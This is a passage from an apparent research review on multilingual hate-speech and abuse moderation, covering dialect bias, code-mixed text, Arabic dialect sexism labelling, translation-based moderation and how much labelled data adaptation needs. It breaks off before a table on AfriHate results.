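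In Arabic and Turkish, the technical problem is harder to separate from the financial one. Moderating all eight languages would take 21,665 reviewers, but the costs and wages in the audit imply that English and German would need only about 1,600 of them. The researchers say Arabic and Turkish make the total so high because detection is hardest there. A poor detector ranks more harmless posts above the hateful ones, so a platform has to pay more reviewers to achieve the same protection.

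The total cost, 7.9% of revenue, also depends on low wages. The simulation adjusts pay for local prices, which gives $20 an hour for English and $4.53 for Arabic. If every reviewer earned $20, the same staffing would cost about a quarter of Twitter's revenue. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three at that wage would cost about 8%, but more of the decisions would probably be wrong.

The simulation also relies on Perspective to rank the tweets. Perspective is closing, and its users will get no direct help switching to another service, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Large platforms have their own detectors, which may be better, but a smaller platform that relies on Perspective will have to find a replacement and test it in each language.

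## Why are dialects, mixed languages and local usage misread?

English has more training text than any other language, but moderation systems still misread what some English speakers write. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Classifiers often treat its ordinary words as signs of abuse. Similar errors affect people who mix languages, use Latin letters for a language usually written in another script, or use a word in a local sense. Some of these errors are plain misreadings, but in other cases native speakers disagree about whether a comment is harmful, and a model with better language skills wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

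### African American English

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Google's Perspective API scored the first sentence as 95% toxic and the second as 6%, according to Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They traced such scores to the training data. Using a model built from 60 million tweets and census data, they estimated the dialect of each tweet in two widely used collections that crowdworkers had labelled. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, of about 100,000, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive".

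Next they trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets.

Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on White-aligned ones (88%). Annotators had labelled close to nine in ten of the AAE tweets offensive, if not more, so a classifier that flagged almost everything in AAE usually matched their labels. If some of those labels were wrong, the real rate of wrongful flags was higher than 46%.

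To test whether the labels were wrong, Sap and colleagues asked new crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. Workers who were told nothing about dialect said an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That share was about a fifth lower, at 33.1%, among workers who were told the likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers in these two groups may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of all the workers were white.

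Other researchers have found the same bias with other data and models. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found it in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open toxicity model scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

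Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove the bias. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets than on standard English ones. Telling a language model the dialect increased the bias, although the same information had made people more lenient.

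Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten language groups. The models matched human ratings only about half the time and were about as unreliable in standard varieties as in dialects, with accuracy differing by only about 4 percentage points on average. Most of the dialect text came from machine translation or from rules that alter standard sentences, which probably reproduce a dialect's grammar better than its slang.

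A shortage of English text can't explain the bias against AAE. Sabadin and colleagues argue that the problem lies partly in what models learn from the data, and the mislabelled tweets support this argument. Training a model on more AAE text with the same kind of labels would reinforce the same mistake.

### Slurs, identity words and commercial services

Some words are an attack when outsiders use them but a sign of solidarity within a group. The HateCheck tests include the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and others that use the same word as an insult. In the original HateCheck study, four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless cases with reclaimed slurs, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly uses of slurs.

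In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial services had fixed such problems. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million English queries to five services that websites use to screen posts. The table shows the results for two of their four datasets, one rich in implied hate and stereotypes, the other in open insults. It lists the share of harmless posts flagged, then the share of hateful posts missed.

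| Service | Implied hate | Open hate, short posts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 13% / 25% | 44% / 20% |
| Google | 50% / 22% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft | 32% / 42% | 61% / 10% |
| OpenAI | 9% / 53% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective | 22% / 55% | 42% / 21% |

Four of the five services flagged far more harmless posts in the dataset with open hate and missed far more hate in the other dataset. Amazon's service didn't follow this pattern for missed hate. Systems that rely heavily on vocabulary would be expected to make these errors. As with other test sets, these rates don't predict how the services perform on a platform.

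To isolate the effect of single words, the researchers replaced words for a minority with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24. In one of the datasets, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities were hateful, so a model trained on similar data could easily learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of hate. In an extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

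The researchers also read 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% to 27% of the wrongful flags, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs made up to 10%. Dialect accounted for only 1% to 7%, but the posts were not chosen to represent dialect speakers, so this low share doesn't show that the services handle dialect well. Implied hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a name the service apparently didn't recognise.

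The services have probably changed since 2024, but which one a website picks can still matter a great deal. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems' results differed most for groups defined by education, interests or class.

### Mixed languages, Latin letters and long words

Moderation of non-English posts can go wrong before any model judges them. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists who build language tools or detect harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages, and four worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. Their accounts explain how errors arise but don't measure how often.

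Language detection is the first weak point. Tamil is easy to recognise in its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters and mix in English. The tools that researchers use to collect posts often label such text as English. Detection tools also confuse Tamil-English with Kannada-English and Telugu-English, because the three Indian languages share many roots. These errors can send a post to the wrong reviewers. They also affect future models, because posts labelled as English are left out of the Tamil training data.

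Romanised text has no fixed spelling. The Hindi word for "not" can appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*, and a model that recognises only one of these may miss the negation and mistake a defence for an attack. This may partly explain why guard models did barely better than guessing on Hindi in Latin letters.

Some systems try to standardise spelling first, for example by shortening "baaaad" to "bad". In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes". People stretch *ama* into *aammaa* to show enthusiasm, like "yeesss", but they also stretch *amma* the same way in insults aimed at women. One Tamil researcher reported that models often misread such cases and fail to flag the insult.

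Long words cause another kind of error. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokeniser built mostly on other languages may split the word inside these parts instead of between them. Words that mix languages are harder still. In the Swahili-English hashtag #TupataneTuesday, used by protesters in Kenya, a tool has to identify the first half as Swahili before it can find *tu-* (we), *-pat-* (meet) and *-ane* (each other).

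Stemming, which reduces words to a root, can also hide abuse. One Tamil word for nipples is common in sexual harassment, but stemming tools often reduce it to a root that means "sprout", so the classifier misses it. This problem is easier to avoid than the others because today's encoders and general language models usually work without stemming, though they still need a tokeniser.

A system can process every word correctly and still miss what people mean. During the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people used *madoadoa*, Swahili for "spots", to stir up hatred. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. A keyword list from the first election would have missed *sipangwi*. Systems can also mistake harmless phrases for harmful ones. A practitioner at a US company said that models learn from Western news to link "Allahu Akbar"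 with terrorism, although people use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) is the best recent comparison of dialects within one language. It covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, taken from videos on topics such as marriage, work and dress. For each dialect, three people born and living in the country labelled every comment as sexist or not, and the majority decided the final label. Comments counted as sexist if they demeaned women, discriminated against them, reinforced stereotypes about them or justified harm to them. About 42% were labelled sexist, a much larger share than in ordinary YouTube comments, because the researchers had used a language model to find likely examples.

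They fine-tuned two Arabic encoders on about 1,500 comments per dialect. They also gave the definition and eight labelled examples to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general model from OpenAI, and to four language models built for Arabic. The table shows each model's macro-F1.

| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.837 |
| AraBERT (encoder) | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.776 |
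| MARBERT (encoder) | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| ALLaM (Arabic model) | 0.688 | 0.605 | 0.712 |
| Atlas-Chat (adapted to Moroccan) | 0.676 | 0.577 | 0.742 |
| Jais-2 (Arabic model) | 0.677 | 0.558 | 0.622 |
| Fanar (Arabic model) | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.675 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over AraBERT was statistically clear only in Moroccan Arabic. The four Arabic language models trailed both encoders in every dialect, though the comparison was uneven because they had eight examples and the encoders had 1,500. English instructions gave better results than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons.

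All five language models did worst in Egyptian Arabic. The Egyptian comments included fewer sexist ones and fewer that annotators disagreed on, but these differences explained at most 0.027 of the performance gaps, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. A comment's distance from standard Arabic also explained little of the gap. The models may have learned Egyptian less well, which would fit the poor results of guard models on Egyptian test cases. The Egyptian annotators may also have judged what counts as sexist differently from the Saudi and Moroccan ones. Because each dialect had its own annotators, the data can't separate these explanations.

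GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders had fairly similar scores but made very different kinds of mistakes. Wrongful flags made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, while the encoders' errors were split about evenly between wrongful flags and misses. The encoders missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 3% to 11%.

Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by content. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave advice on religion or modesty, such as an Egyptian comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is a duty for Muslim women. Another 22 neutrally debated gender roles, money or law. The 73 sexist comments that only the encoders missed were often less blunt. Twenty prescribed roles for women or praised them in a limiting way, such as a Saudi comment that a wife's duty is obedience and raising children.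 Another 21 had a sexist generalisation buried in a longer comment.

These models have similar macro-F1 scores, but a platform using GPT-5.6 Terra would risk removing religious discussion, while one using an encoder would leave up more sexist content that contains no insult.

### Whose judgement defines harm?

All these error rates depend on who wrote the labels. One Tamil researcher in the interviews said that gig workers, who are usually men, would call "you are my sweetheart" harmless, but women who had experienced harassment recognised it as part of a pattern. Her team's experts also knew that "shuttlecock" can be an insult for Muslim women who wear the burqa. Another participant's company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't know.

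Annotators' beliefs matter as well as their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys, and in the larger one 641 Americans rated 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were also slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist (0.09). Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to correct the labels, and it probably matters more that annotators know the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of software that detects emotions, used only African American annotators fluent in the dialect to label tweets with many AAE features.

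Even annotators who share a dialect often disagree. In the Arabic study, the three annotators who labelled each comment split on 34% of comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist, although all nine annotators did very well on clear test cases. A majority label hides this disagreement because it is the same for a 2–1 vote as for a 3–0 vote. GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that divided the annotators. An annotator picked at random would differ from the majority on a third of those comments, so much of what counts as model error there is ordinary human disagreement. But the same models were also wrong on 9% to 23% of the unanimous comments, where annotator disagreement can't explain the errors.

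One way to tell a misreading from a dispute about the rule is to check whether people's judgments change once they learn what the words mean. In the 2019 experiment on AAE, workers who were told the dialect were less likely to call a tweet offensive than workers who weren't, which suggests that some people misread the tweets when they don't know the dialect. When people who fully understand a comment still disagree about it, they are disagreeing about what the rule covers, and more training text won't resolve that.

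The comments on modesty are harder to judge. All three annotators had called 23 of the 35 comments not sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same written definition as they did. By the annotators' standard, the model was wrong. But one could reasonably argue that telling women how to dress reinforces a stereotype, which the definition covers. Bazaid and Zubiaga can't tell whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently. Local annotators aren't automatically right either. Each group had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote her on what demeans women. A platform has to decide such cases in its written rules, with examples from each community, because otherwise the model's interpretation becomes the rule.

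Models can't reliably identify which comments are disputed and should go to human reviewers. The best model ranked disputed comments above unanimous ones with an AUC of 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple classifier based on word counts. Training encoders on the share of annotators who called a comment sexist, instead of the majority label, brought their predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments but usually moved them further away on clear ones. Until models improve, a platform that keeps each annotator's label can at least count errors on unanimous and disputed comments separately.

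## Can posts be translated into English instead?

Moderation models usually work best in English, so a platform could translate posts into English and moderate the translations. For languages with good machine translation, this often works better than the available off-the-shelf classifiers. It works badly when the abuse depends on a slur, a tone or a local reference. The languages with the weakest classifiers also usually have the weakest translation.

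### Three uses of translation

A platform can translate each post and use an English model to classify the result. This takes no labelled posts in the original language, and any improvement to the English model helps every language. But the platform pays to translate every post, and the translator's errors add to the English model's. Suppose the abuse survives translation in 80% of abusive posts, and the English model catches 90% of those and none of the rest. The platform then catches 72% of abusive posts, so a model that works on the original posts and catches 75% would be better.

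A developer can instead translate labelled English training data into the language of the posts and train a model on it. The developer pays for translation only once, the English labels can be reused, and the finished model classifies the original posts without translating them.

The platform can instead write its instructions to a general model in English and leave the post in its original language. This costs nothing extra, and most models follow instructions best in English.

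### Where translating posts helps

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared translating posts into English before classifying them with classifying them directly. It covered 17 languages and used posts and comments that people had written and labelled. Some of the direct classifiers were trained on a different kind of text from the test, for example social media posts when the test consisted of video comments. Translating into English gave a higher AUC than these classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, but it did better than classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test in only three of seven.

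The 13 wins slightly overstate the advantage of translation, because the researchers took the best result for each language from many combinations of translator and English classifier, while far fewer classifiers could handle the original text. But when they used a single multilingual classifier for both versions, the English version still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems. The collection the researchers used to measure the amount of web text has 428 million German documents and 280,000 Amharic ones. They warn that translating posts could therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages, even while it improves average performance.

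A general model used as a translator may also refuse to translate abuse, and a post it refuses never reaches the classifier. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did this in the Meta study. Further training on translation stopped the refusals in every case the researchers checked by hand, but AUC improved mostly in well-resourced languages.

The same small model also judged posts better after translation in six of seven languages with few resources. Current models read these languages better, so they have less to gain from translation. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much, using tests of newer models on chatbot requests in ten African languages and on their English originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 15% better at telling safe from unsafe requests in English. A platform would gain less than that from translating real posts, because it would be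 using machine translations instead of English originals. One small model adapted to African languages did slightly better in those languages than in English, so translation would not help it.

### Hateful memes in six languages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, found the opposite. They tested seven general models that read both images and text, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, and two specialised meme detectors. The memes came from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish online communities. The researchers translated each caption into the other five languages with Google Translate and left the picture unchanged. They report that every general model had a lower F1 on the translated captions, and they chart the losses but don't give an average.

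The two studies tested translation under different conditions. At Meta, translation often let the platform use a different, better classifier. In the meme study, the same model processed both versions, so translation could help only if the model handled English better than the original language, and it removed information either way. The meme study is therefore good evidence against translating posts for a general model that already handles the original language, but much weaker evidence against translating them when a platform's only good classifier is in English.

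Lost meaning may not explain the whole drop. Native speakers rated samples of the English translations on a four-point scale, and those from German got a perfect 4 for meaning, while Spanish got 2.9 and Bengali 3. Yet the researchers report a drop for German too, although the German set had only 179 memes, so its scores are imprecise. Any words inside the picture also stayed in the original language, so the models received a mix of languages, which a more careful system could avoid.

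### What disappears in translation

In one of the Arabic memes, someone in a lovers' quarrel complains, roughly, "You made me hate girls." An Arabic speaker would take this as harmless exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating", because the verb is weaker here than the English "hate". The model flagged the literal translation as hatred of women.

Translation can also hide abuse. Wang and colleagues found that Bengali sarcasm often became a plain, harmless statement in English, and that Arabic dialect and references to regional politics turned into neutral phrases. Slurs may have no English equivalent. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), 61 of GPT-3.5's errors on Spanish tweets involved regional slang or idioms, which Google Translate had often softened.

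*Omnilingual MT* calls these two kinds of error added toxicity and deleted toxicity. It concentrates on added toxicity because people who use translations mind it more. Deleted toxicity is at least as serious for moderation because it hides abuse, so a translation system that tones down insults may suit most of its users but still be a bad choice for moderating a platform.

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested how often translation changes a moderation decision. Five models labeled about 4,500 Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated each post into English and labeled it again.

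| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The researchers call the last column "missed-in-Urdu", but they didn't check which label was right. Some of these posts may be abuse that the model missed in Urdu, and others may be harmless posts that sounded worse in English, like the Arabic meme.

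The choice of translator also matters. In a sample of 125 posts, translating with Google Translate changed 12% to 15% of the three larger models' labels, while translating with NLLB, an open system from Meta, changed 19% to 25%. Depending on the model, 14% to 23% of posts received different labels under the two translations. A platform that switched translators could therefore change many of its decisions without changing its rules or its classifier.

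Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that machine-translated text has simpler sentences and odder word combinations than text people write, so an English classifier has to classify English unlike what people post. They also object on principle to making English the language in which every community's speech is judged. They accept that translation can catch obvious violations.

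### What translated training data can teach

A model can learn a lot from translated data. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) machine-translated an English dataset of chatbot conversations into eight languages and trained a guard model on it. Its F1 for harmful content averaged 82 over eight tests in nine languages, compared with 64 for a guard built on the same base model and trained only in English. They also had a language model put in local references before translation. For an Indian audience, it changed a request for a joke about Jews to one about Sikhs. This raised F1 by only about one point.

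That could mean that local detail matters little, but the tests were not well suited to finding out because several are translations from English. The training data has the same limitation. Every example originated in English and fits a list of harms written for English, so an insult that exists only in Thai cannot appear in it. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss harms specific to a culture.

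A developer doesn't have to translate training data into every language. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model meant for 100 languages. Its developers translated the training data into only 13 well-resourced languages, chosen to represent groups of similar ones. This saves money and avoids bad translations, but the model then depends on cross-lingual transfer for the other 87 languages, and transfer is weakest for the slurs and coded words that translation also loses.

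The paper by Lucas and colleagues distinguishes global harms, such as instructions for making weapons, from local ones, such as caste slurs. A translated example of a global harm is still a good training example. Translation can't supply local harms that were never in the English data, and those that were in it can lose their meaning when translated. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives the example of a request for an American politician's Social Security number, translated perfectly into Bengali. A model or reader without a familiar equivalent may not recognize the request as dangerous.

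The "dual curse" in the paper's title is that chatbots give more harmful and less useful answers in languages with little text. According to the paper, harmful answers from GPT-4 rose from 1% in English to 35% in such languages, and its ability to follow instructions fell by 20 percentage points. These figures come mainly from one 2024 study, and Lucas and colleagues say others should replicate it. They trace the problem to pretraining and doubt that later safety training, translated or not, can solve it.

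Their own experiment suggests that later training can do more than this implies. They tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects, so translation played no part. Average accuracy was 83% in standard American English and 67% across the dialects. Further training that took account of dialect raised accuracy to 97% and almost closed the gap, though miss rates remained about six percentage points higher for six of the dialect communities. Examples in the right variety therefore matter when training on translated data, and machine translation usually produces the standard variety.

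Some evidence also suggests that local content is not always harder for models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, removed the harmful words from English requests to chatbots, translated what was left, and filled the gaps either with general terms or with local groups, events and organisations. On one of their two test sets, seven of eight open models gave harmful answers less often to the localised requests than to the merely translated ones. But they localised only requests where a local name fitted, and a chatbot refusing a request is performing a different task from a classifier recognising an insult.

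Azime and colleagues used translation in a way that avoids some of these problems. They had a language model write scenarios in English for each African country. Native speakers checked whether the scenarios were plausible and true to local life, then corrected the wording after machine translation. They trained a small general model on requests and suitable answers from this data, and its F1 at telling safe from unsafe requests in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The test requests came from the same process, so the gain could be smaller on text that people wrote.

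### English instructions, original posts

English instructions are the easiest of the three uses to defend, because the model still receives every word of the post. They gave better results in 34 of 40 comparisons on sexist comments in Arabic dialects. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025), they also improved GPT-4's F1 on tweets in two South African languages, by 1.0% for Sepedi and 1.5% for Setswana, although the task was sentiment classification, not moderation.

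Wang and colleagues recommend writing instructions in the language of the meme, but their results are mixed. Without examples in the prompt, five of the seven general models had a higher average F1 with English instructions. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 22% of harmless Arabic memes with English instructions and 57% with Arabic ones, apparently because the Arabic instructions made it react to single words. When the prompt included one example of each label, chosen by native speakers, four of the seven did better with instructions in the meme's language. The best choice depends on the model, and a platform can easily test both.

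Asking a model to explain its decisions in English carries a separate risk. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes a Chinese post that called a group by a slur and said they should get out of the city. Llama 3.1 8B cited the slur when it explained its decision in Chinese, but its English explanation left the slur out and described general hostility. A reviewer who relied on the English explanation would not know which word had led to the decision.

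### When is translation a reasonable stopgap?

For languages that translate well into English, such as German or Spanish, a platform can reasonably translate posts until it has a classifier trained on similar posts. It will probably catch threats and open insults more reliably than abuse that relies on irony or slang. Once it has a trained classifier, or a general model that handles the language well, translation will often make the results worse.

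The case for translating posts is weaker for languages that systems translate poorly, even if nothing else is available. Omnilingual MT covers 1,600 languages, but that doesn't guarantee it can handle slang, mixed languages or improvised spelling. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists dialect and mixed-language text among the inputs where translation errors are most likely to carry over into the classifier. A classifier that works on the original text may be the better stopgap. One built for Omnilingual MT averaged an AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages when its developers trained it only on English and Spanish, though it may have done poorly on some of them.

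A flag based on a translation is a better reason to send a post to a human reviewer than to delete it. The reviewer should see the original beside the translation and ideally be able to read the original language. Meta's reviewers who work from machine translations would miss the same slurs and irony as the English model, so they can't be relied on to correct its mistakes.

A platform also has to test the method on its own posts in each language, since a translator that does well on news articles may fail on insults. This test requires posts labelled by native speakers, and the platform turned to translation because it had too few of those. But a few hundred are enough for a rough test, while training a classifier usually takes thousands.

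## How much does adapting a model to a language help?

Adaptation usually helps a lot, and the first few hundred labelled posts bring most of the improvement. In most published comparisons on the same posts, adapted models beat unadapted general models. But many of those comparisons used general models from 2024, and a newer general model has matched adapted models in Arabic dialects. Adaptation can also make a model flag more harmless posts while it catches more abuse, which F1 scores don't show.

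### Five ways to adapt a model

| Method | Data needed | Fault it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | A lot of unlabelled text | The model reads the language, or its informal spelling, badly |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of labelled posts | The model has wrong ideas about what is abusive |
| Examples in the prompt | About 5 to 20 labelled posts | The model misunderstands the rule or the form of answer |
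| Small classifier on embeddings | Hundreds or thousands of labelled posts | The same as fine-tuning, if the embeddings capture the language well |
| Separate thresholds | A few hundred labelled posts per language | Scores run too high or too low in one language |

Continued pretraining trains an encoder further on its original fill-in-the-gaps task, using new, unlabeled text in one language or from one kind of source. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) used a version of XLM-R trained on another 198 million tweets, because it did much better than ordinary XLM-R in first experiments. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) applies the method to African social media. A model can learn slang and spelling this way, but not how a platform distinguishes rude posts from hateful ones.

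Fine-tuning can teach a model to distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones in a particular language. The developer shows the model posts that native speakers have labelled, compares its answers with theirs, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. This is how a model learns that an Italian swear word is usually harmless. It will also learn the annotators' mistakes, as classifiers did when annotators mislabelled posts in African American English. For large models, developers often use LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

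Putting a few labelled posts in the prompt, before the post to be judged, changes none of the model's parameters. The platform can replace these examples the same day if a word changes meaning, but the model has to process them again with every post.

An embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A developer can take embeddings from an existing model and train only a small classifier on them. This takes little compute, but if the embedding model gives an insult and a harmless phrase nearly the same numbers, the classifier can't distinguish them.

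To set a threshold for one language, the platform scores labelled posts, finds the score that gives an acceptable false positive rate, and checks how many harmful posts fall below it. This moves the cut-off without improving how the model ranks posts, so it can't help if the model gives harmful and harmless posts similar scores. Some guard systems don't have an adjustable threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a system that does, lists four competing systems that don't, including Qwen3Guard.

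### How many labelled posts are enough?

Röttger and colleagues made the first careful measurement. They fine-tuned 3,000 models on hate speech in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian, using between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts for each model. With so few posts, results depend heavily on which ones are chosen, so they drew ten random samples of each size. Some models were built for a single language and others were multilingual. Most of the multilingual models were first trained on 20,000 English posts.

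The table shows macro-F1 after training on 20, 200 and 2,000 posts in the language.

| Language | Single-language model | Multilingual model, English first |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 / 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 / 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.47 / 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Arabic | 0.48 / 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.40 / 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.73 / 0.77 |

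The Italian model gained 33 points from the first 180 extra posts and 6 from the next 1,800. English data helped most when there were few posts in the target language. In Portuguese, a model trained first on English did as well with 100 posts as the single-language model did with 300. With 2,000 posts, starting with English no longer helped, and the single-language models were slightly ahead in four of the five languages.

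For the single-language Spanish model, the researchers fitted the curve

macro-F1 = 0.29 + 0.079 × ln(number of labelled posts)

Each doubling of the data therefore adds about 5.5 points. Going from 100 posts to 200 takes 100 new labels, but the same gain starting from 1,000 posts takes 1,000 new labels. The formula slightly overestimates the gain for larger datasets. It predicts 18 points between 200 and 2,000 posts, but the actual gain was 12.

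These scores come from test posts that the original researchers had collected in the same way as the training posts. On the HateCheck cases, which cover many more targets, further training could make the models worse. As the Arabic training set grew from 20 posts to 2,000, the model that had started with English fell from 0.60 to 0.31 on HateCheck, and the Hindi one fell from 0.57 to 0.33. A program that labels everything harmless scores 0.23. The models were moving towards labelling everything harmless, so they missed more hate even as their scores on the familiar kind of post rose.

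Röttger and colleagues blame narrow data. The Arabic posts came from searches for hate between Islamic sects, and the Hindi ones from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. The HateCheck cases are in Egyptian Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which may have made the results worse. The researchers advise labelling a small batch, testing the model on more than one kind of text, and collecting posts in several ways before labelling more.

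They drew their posts at random and suggested that choosing them deliberately would work better. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, took this approach to abuse of women and gender minorities. They used active learning, where each round of labelling concentrates on posts the current model is unsure about or that differ from those already labelled. This makes sense for a rare kind of abuse, since a random sample of 45,000 Kenyan tweets from the HateDay project contained only 17 examples. But their main experiments don't compare active learning with random selection, so they can't show how much labelling it saved.

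In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) asked whether English is the best language to start from. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a general model with eight billion parameters, separately on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all of them. The version trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi posts, the same as the version trained on Hindi. The version trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian posts, one point below the version trained on Persian. Similarity between languages predicted the results better than the size or age of the datasets did, but the correlation was only moderate (0.46).

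Combining all 14 languages in one training set lowered scores on several of the smaller datasets, by 16 points in Persian and Malay, 13 in Bengali and 12 in Hindi, while scores in English, French, Spanish and German improved. Combining only languages that had improved one another's scores raised scores by about 3 points on average and lowered none. The average gain is probably a bit high, since the researchers chose the groups using results on the same test posts.

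### Fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is the first large collection of hateful and abusive posts in African languages. It contains tweets from 2012 to 2023 in fifteen languages. The published training and test sets total about 90,000 tweets, more than the 75,000 that Mustafa and Wu report.

Twitter's search tool recognised only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched for tweets by keyword, hashtag, user and location. Native speakers suggested keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected every tweet by hand. Existing language detection tools often failed on this kind of text, so the team trained its own.

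Keyword searches still returned mostly harmless tweets in some languages. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight languages, annotators therefore first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. Three or four native speakers then labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided its label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu.

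The datasets are very uneven. Swahili has about 21,000 tweets, nearly 4,000 of them hateful, while Algerian Arabic has 1,250 tweets and Yorùbá has only 150 hateful tweets.

The team fine-tuned four models built for African languages and prompted ten general ones. The best African-language model was AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder pretrained on all fifteen languages. The best general model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives their macro-F1 over the three labels, then their F1 for hateful tweets alone.

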